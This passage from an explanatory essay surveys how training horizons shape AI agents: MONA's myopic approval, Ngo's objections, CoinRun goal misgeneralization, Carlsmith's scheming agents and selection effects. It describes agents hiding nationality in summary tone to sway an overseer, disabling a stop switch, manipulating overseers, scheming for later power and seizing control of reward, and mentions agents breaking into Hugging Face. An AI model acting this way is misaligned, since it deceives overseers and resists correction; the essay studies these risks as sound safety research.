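Judging an action in advance is difficult, so it would be easier if the overseer could see how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. They gave the summary to an untrained copy of the model and used the resulting decision as the approval, instead of rating the summary itself. The training was still myopic, but the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone affected the copy's decision.

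They rank the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| A forecast of how the overseer would finish the task | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| A forecast of how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer has to see why the action helps |
| A forecast from a prediction market or research team | Forecasters may foresee a hack's high reward and not mention that it is a hack |
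| The result when the overseer finishes the task | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary training |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary training |

The second row describes the approval in the two language-model experiments, and the authors expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

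### The cost in performance

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent's policy is the best possible if the approval is the true value of the next state under the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can surpass a perfect imitator of that expert.

Both results measure success by the task reward. If that reward has a loophole, the best possible policy exploits it, and a MONA agent trained with perfect approval of this kind would learn to do the same. The approval in the camera experiment was safe because the researchers based it on what they wanted rather than on the task reward.

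The drawback of MONA is that an agent is unlikely to learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. In Go the score is exactly right, so there is no reason to give up such moves. When the reward is unreliable, an equally baffling plan might be a hack, and people may be unable to tell it from a good plan.

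Designers can choose an intermediate horizon by letting the agent optimise rewards for the next $M$ steps and adding approval for the state it then reaches. Unlike a discount factor, this gives rewards beyond the horizon no direct weight. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and more prone to hacking. In one small example from the paper, though, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better path happens to start with the better first step.

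The size of each step also matters. If the foreman approves whole routes, the robot can do a lot of damage within one step. If he approves each second of an eight-hour shift separately, he has to make 28,800 judgements. The paper recommends steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable harm, but acknowledges that the necessary size is uncertain for a very capable agent.

The MONA paper, published 18 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm.

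### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has large disadvantages and little benefit. Suppose an agent sends an email. Ordinary training can delay the reward until a useful reply arrives, but a myopic overseer has to judge the email before anyone replies. Ngo thinks the overseer might need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent if the task is long or unfamiliar.

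He also showed that any approval function has an equivalent ordinary reward. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows, define

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

If the next state is predictable, moving the last term to the other side gives $M = R + \gamma \max M$, which is the equation for the best return obtainable after each action under reward $R$. An ordinary agent with reward $R$ and a myopic agent with approval $M$ therefore have the same best behaviour, so myopic training alone can't make an agent safe if the overseer approves of the wrong things.

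Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, agreed that the two were equivalent in this sense but thought people's mistakes would be less dangerous with approval. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan the best one, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to, because the overseer judges each action separately. For example, a person watching the boat-racing agent go round in circles would not have approved. Ngo replied that a person giving ordinary rewards would have noticed too. He also argued that if gaining power helped with the task, an overseer who approved of useful actions would approve of gaining power. Shah answered that the overseer could disapprove once the agent went too far.

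They disagree most about manipulation. Filan put Ngo's main example to Lindner. An agent writes a book one paragraph at a time, and after each paragraph the overseer imagines the rest of the book and rates its prospects. If the agent is working towards a book of pro-AI propaganda, the overseer may imagine that book and be won over by it, or expect it to sell. The overseer then gives the first paragraph high approval even though the rest doesn't exist yet.

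Ngo argued that if the overseer's forecast were too vague for the propaganda to work, it would also be too vague for other complicated tasks. To approve of the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it, an overseer needs a very detailed forecast. Earlier in the interview with Filan, Lindner defended MONA more generally by arguing that a hack has to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest plan, and that the hacks an agent is likely to stumble on will look strange.

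The experiments give Shah's side some support. The overseers in the language-model tasks were crude, and one checked only for nationality, yet they removed the hacks that ordinary training produced. The loan experiment with an untrained decision-maker also bears out Ngo's 2020 warning to Shah that manipulation could return if the overseer looked at later events before approving. But none of the tasks required an overseer to judge a long plan by an agent more capable than itself, which is where Ngo expects myopic training to fail. The experiments also don't show whether the trained agent is short-sighted. The philosopher Carlsmith argues that short episodes designed to produce long-term planning can also make an agent more likely to have goals that reach beyond the episode.

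### MONA in an agent like MuZero or Dreamer

Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA on an agent with a learned world model, so we can only infer its effect on MuZero or Dreamer. These agents use a value function to address the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the difficulty of linking actions to their long-term consequences. MONA is designed to leave most of the work of linking actions to consequences to the overseer.

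A MuZero-like agent would have to stop adding up rewards along its imagined paths. It would look one step ahead, predict the immediate reward and the approval, and choose the action with the highest total. It would also have to stop using its value function. Suppose the designers tried to save the foreman's time by using that function as the approval. That would make the objective

$$r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

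which is the ordinary objective again, along with its incentive to disable the stop switch.

Training only for the next step could make an agent much less capable. MuZero improves by repeatedly searching and learning from the results. With approval based on a fixed expert, MONA guarantees only one round of improvement on that expert. Updating the approval to match the agent's latest play would restart the cycle and bring back ordinary reinforcement learning. In Go, where every reward before the last move is zero, nearly all of the agent's skill would have to come from whoever approved the moves.

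The intermediate version of MONA seems to suit Dreamer better. The agent could keep its imagined rollouts of about 15 steps and replace the critic with an overseer's approval of the final state. Because so much of the return comes after the rollout ends, the overseer would have to judge nearly everything that mattered. Dreamer practises on far too many imagined states for a person to rate, so a network would have to learn to predict the approval. The actor could then learn to exploit that network's mistakes within a single rollout.

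Dreamer can generate video, so the foreman could watch the predicted results of pushing through the glassware before deciding whether to approve. He would see the glass break, but he would be judging the agent's own continuation in a simulator, which ranks fifth of six above. A plan that produced a misleadingly good video would earn high approval.

However, a MuZero-like model, which normally has no need to predict broken glass, might learn to do so if it were trained to predict approval. If the foreman consistently marked the robot down for breaking glass, the model could predict his approval only by learning which actions broke it.

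Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to prevent reward hacking without giving up the value function. They treat each new piece of experience as a possible change to what the agent values. Their method forecasts how training would go with and without that experience, so that the agent's current values can guide what it learns from. The agent can still pass credit back from later rewards, but the method relies on its current values being good. If a warehouse robot had only ever valued parcels, the method would not stop it from learning to drive through glassware to deliver them.

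## Whether short-horizon training produces a short-sighted agent

Episode limits, discounting and MONA determine which rewards are credited to an action during training, but the trained agent's aims may have a different horizon. Suppose the warehouse robot learns in a simulator that resets completely after every shift, so nothing it does can affect the next shift. In that simulator, a robot that wants parcels on the dock by closing time will behave like one that wants parcels on the dock for the rest of time. Both deliver 480 parcels a shift and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either aim.

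In a real warehouse, the two aims can conflict. The robot could spend its last ten minutes clearing an aisle, which would mean ten fewer parcels today but twenty more tomorrow. Only the robot with the longer aim would do this, and training would make it less likely to do so again. But if the opportunity arises once in 1,000 shifts, the longer aim reduces the reward by an average of 0.01 parcels per shift, or about 0.002%. Training may never correct such a small difference. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that agents can behave identically in training for different reasons, then very differently once people start using them.

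### Goals that reach past the episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes *within-episode goals*, which give an agent no reason to care about anything after the episode, from *beyond-episode goals*, which do. He defines an episode as the period over which training punishes an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, this period could be at most six months, because later events could not have affected the training. It can also be longer than what designers call an episode. For example, Carlsmith notes that someone might treat each word that a language model predicts as an episode, although training also rewards the model for computations that help it predict later words.

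Carlsmith's simplest reason why short episodes might produce a beyond-episode goal is that goals do not come with time limits. A model that gets five minutes for a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal need not expire after five minutes. The agent may also measure time in its own units, such as steps. If the warehouse robot learns that it has 28,800 steps to deliver its parcels, and the staff switch it off halfway through and restart it a week later, its goals for the "shift" extend over a week.

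Carlsmith also considers an agent that starts with a mix of habits and impulses and later works out what it wants. It might settle on a goal with no time limit, as some people do after reflecting on ethics. He doubts that these people are a good guide to AI, since many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

His main reason not to expect beyond-episode goals is that training doesn't directly encourage them, and penalizes them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century would score badly. Developers can also deliberately offer the agent a choice between reward now and a larger benefit after the episode, and train it not to choose the later benefit.

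The traps work best before the agent understands that it is in training. After that, an agent with a beyond-episode goal might refuse the later benefit so that training would not change its goal. Carlsmith calls an agent a *schemer* if it seeks reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Redwood Research argues that training could favour such an agent. A competent agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run will try to behave in ways that get it selected and deployed, because that leads to more paperclips.

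Training would still have to turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. It changes a network in small steps, and Carlsmith points out that each step would have to increase the reward. Making an agent care about slightly more of the future may not give it any reason to scheme, so the first step might not increase the reward and the change might never start.

These arguments don't establish how likely a beyond-episode goal is. The case against such goals applies to month-long episodes as much as to five-minute ones, but Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make them somewhat more likely, because the agent would get used to thinking about distant consequences. The agent's time horizon also affects what tests can reveal. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to hide its goal from a test at the end, even if developers will retrain it afterwards. But it would have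 a reason to hide its goal if they could shut it down halfway through a long episode. An agent whose goal is limited to the episode can also be ruthless in Byrnes's sense until the episode ends.

### Agents that ran past the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game.

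In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents used an actor and a critic but no world model, and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with $\gamma = 0.999$. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and the agents had learned to go right.

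*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of these coins only because they were on its path.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

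More training is a poor substitute for the right variety of training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this in a task where few levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent trained on randomly drawn levels for 1,500 million steps still misgeneralized more than most agents trained for 200 million steps with methods that choose levels adaptively. For the warehouse robot, this suggests that a few shifts with a conflict between today's parcels and tomorrow's could do more to prevent misgeneralization than thousands of ordinary shifts.

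The critic had learned a different wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times.

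In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to horizons, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent made a detour to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys were useless, and the delay reduced its discounted return. The agent had learned to pursue a means to its reward even when doing so no longer helped.

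However, none of these wrong goals was about how far ahead the agent should look. The experiments show that when several goals earn the same reward, training can't be relied on to produce the intended one, but not that agents tend to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode.

### Tests that vary the training horizon

Recent experiments have varied the training horizon. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents to use websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per task. When the agent with the 5-step limit later had much more time, it still often stopped too early. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer. Those with the shortest training horizon gave up too soon, while those with the longest often kept changing work that was already good enough. On one task, an agent with a medium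 horizon succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13.0 rounds on average. An agent with twice that horizon succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23.1.

These results suggest that agents can carry over a habit of stopping early or late from training. But an agent trained over a short horizon may still have the skill to manage a long task. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found that models trained on shortened tasks did better on longer versions. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how agents that practise reaching nearby goals can learn to reach distant ones. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that practice with distant goals made some agents worse at reaching nearby ones.

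All of these experiments measure persistence or skill, neither of which shows what an agent wants. An agent could work for days towards an aim that ends on Friday, or stop after five steps and still care about what happens next year. To measure how far ahead its aims extend, researchers would have to let it give up some present reward for something valuable after its usual stopping point, and vary the delay.

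### Selection among learners

Training can also reward long-range behaviour without the designers noticing. *Non-myopia stories* lists ways short-sighted training might produce a far-sighted model. One is *meta-learning*, in which an outer learning process adjusts or selects the learners inside it. Even if each learner considers only its next reward, the outer process may adjust or select it based on results that its earlier actions helped cause.

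Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step, it either cooperates or defects. Its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier, which it can't see:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
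| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but it costs a full point at the next step. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ should therefore cooperate only if

$$\gamma \times 1 > \tfrac12$$

Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$, so the agent was supposed to defect. With an ordinary policy-gradient method, it almost always learned to.

They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. After every interval of $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward at the last step of the interval. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although each still had $\gamma = 0$.

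With long intervals, a learner that always cooperates scores 0 and one that always defects scores −0.5, so the outer process copies the cooperator. Surprisingly, the effect also appeared with $T = 1$. If one of five cooperating learners starts defecting, it earns 0.5, and the outer process copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected the time before. The copy then replaces the original, which changes nothing because both defect. One step later, both earn −0.5 while the three cooperators earn 0. The outer process then starts replacing the defectors, and within a few more steps all five cooperate again.

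Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect without any outer process. They used Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$, which estimates the average reward for each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and the effect persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. When such an agent starts defecting, its first defection gives a reward of 0.5 and the following ones give −0.5, so the average for defecting soon falls and cooperation looks at least as good. The result required a starting memory in which defection had gone badly, and without that the agent always learned to defect.

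The researchers also built a simple model of a news website, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network tried to predict what each user would click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The network could therefore become more accurate by changing its audience. With 20 networks and selection every 10 steps, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among networks with the same accuracy, those under selection changed their users more, but only when accuracy was above 60%. The simulation shows what selection can do when these effects exist, but not how strong they are on a real website, because the researchers built them in.

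As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although with 10 learners and $T = 1$ the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work on the simulated news website.

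How much this matters depends on how strong the selection is. Carlsmith expects that outer selection will often be much weaker than the updates inside each learner, and he thinks selection by researchers, who keep the training methods that work best, is weak enough to ignore. A company that copied its best-performing robots every night would be applying selection much closer to what Krueger and colleagues tested.

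### What an explicit planner fixes

Designers can set more of the horizon in code for a planner than for a policy network. If they set $\gamma$ to 0 in a MuZero-like robot after training, the search's scores no longer depend on the value function or any long-range preference stored in it. The policy network still influences which actions the search considers, so habits learned in training could have some effect. Changing $\gamma$ after training would do nothing to a Dreamer-like robot, because its actor chooses actions without using $\gamma$. A policy can also diverge from its own critic, as the actor in CoinRun did.

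With $\gamma$ above 0, the planner depends on its value function, which can be wrong in new states. For example, the robot's battery might always have been full near closing time in training. If one evening it has two minutes left and only enough charge for two more parcels, delivering them is worth about 1.5, while charging for two minutes is worth nothing because the shift will then be over. But a critic that has learned to value a full battery regardless of the time left might value the charged robot at about 5, the return from delivering a parcel a minute forever. Discounted by 120 steps, that is about 3.5, so the robot goes to charge.

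An observer might conclude that the robot was preparing for tomorrow, although its reward, its $\gamma$ and the end of its episode are unchanged. This behavior is closer to the useless keys than to scheming. If the robot keeps learning, it should learn after a few such evenings that late charging earns no reward, and it has no goal that would make it resist the correction.

Selection among learners can change a planner too. In Krueger and colleagues' dilemma, the averages that misled Q-learning would not mislead a planner that could see its previous action, since defecting earns more reward in both rows of the table. But an outer process could still copy networks whose errors happened to favour cooperation. It could also change $\gamma$, if designers let it. In the earlier example of a robot that could disable its stop switch, disabling it gave a higher return once $\gamma$ exceeded about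 0.965. A company that tried different values of $\gamma$ and kept the robots that did the most work would tend to select the ones that disabled the switch, unless it counted that against them.

### When learning never stops

In *continual learning*, an agent keeps training while it does its job, and there may be no reset to mark the end of an episode. Suppose the company updates the robot every night from the day's records. If the value target at closing time bootstraps from the next morning, the objective no longer ends with the shift, and only $\gamma$ limits how far ahead it reaches. If only working seconds count as steps, a parcel delivered one minute after opening still has a weight of about 0.835 at the previous closing time, 16 hours earlier. If the hours when the warehouse is shut also counted, the weight would be about $10^{-75}$.

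The company could instead stop the value target at closing time. The aisles would still be as the robot left them, so Monday's actions would affect Tuesday's rewards. Carlsmith considers an agent that can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. He thinks ordinary policy-gradient training teaches it to take the point, but he isn't sure. Training might reinforce helping if the agent can't tell whether yesterday's agent helped. A day with the extra 10 points would then turn out better than predicted, so training may reinforce whatever the agent did that day, and a habit of helping produces more such days. If the robot's critic could see whether the aisle was clear, it would predict more reward on a clear morning, which should remove most of this effect.

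A further problem is that agents that understand their own training might have their own idea of where an episode ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers AIs that want reward and defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode can be part of a conversation or span many. An AI that saw its whole deployment as one episode would have far more time to take control of its reward than one that expected a score after each task. An AI that cared only about the return on its current action would have less opportunity to do so, and *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that developers could try to produce such an AI with MONA.

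Later changes to the reward could extend an agent's horizon even if each episode had a clear end. Redwood Research asks whether people or other AIs might influence a reward-seeking AI by promising to reinforce its present actions long afterwards, which its developers couldn't prevent. Developers can also create this incentive themselves by editing the rewards for old episodes. Carlsmith warns that an agent may then learn to care that nobody ever changes its recorded reward, which could give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely.
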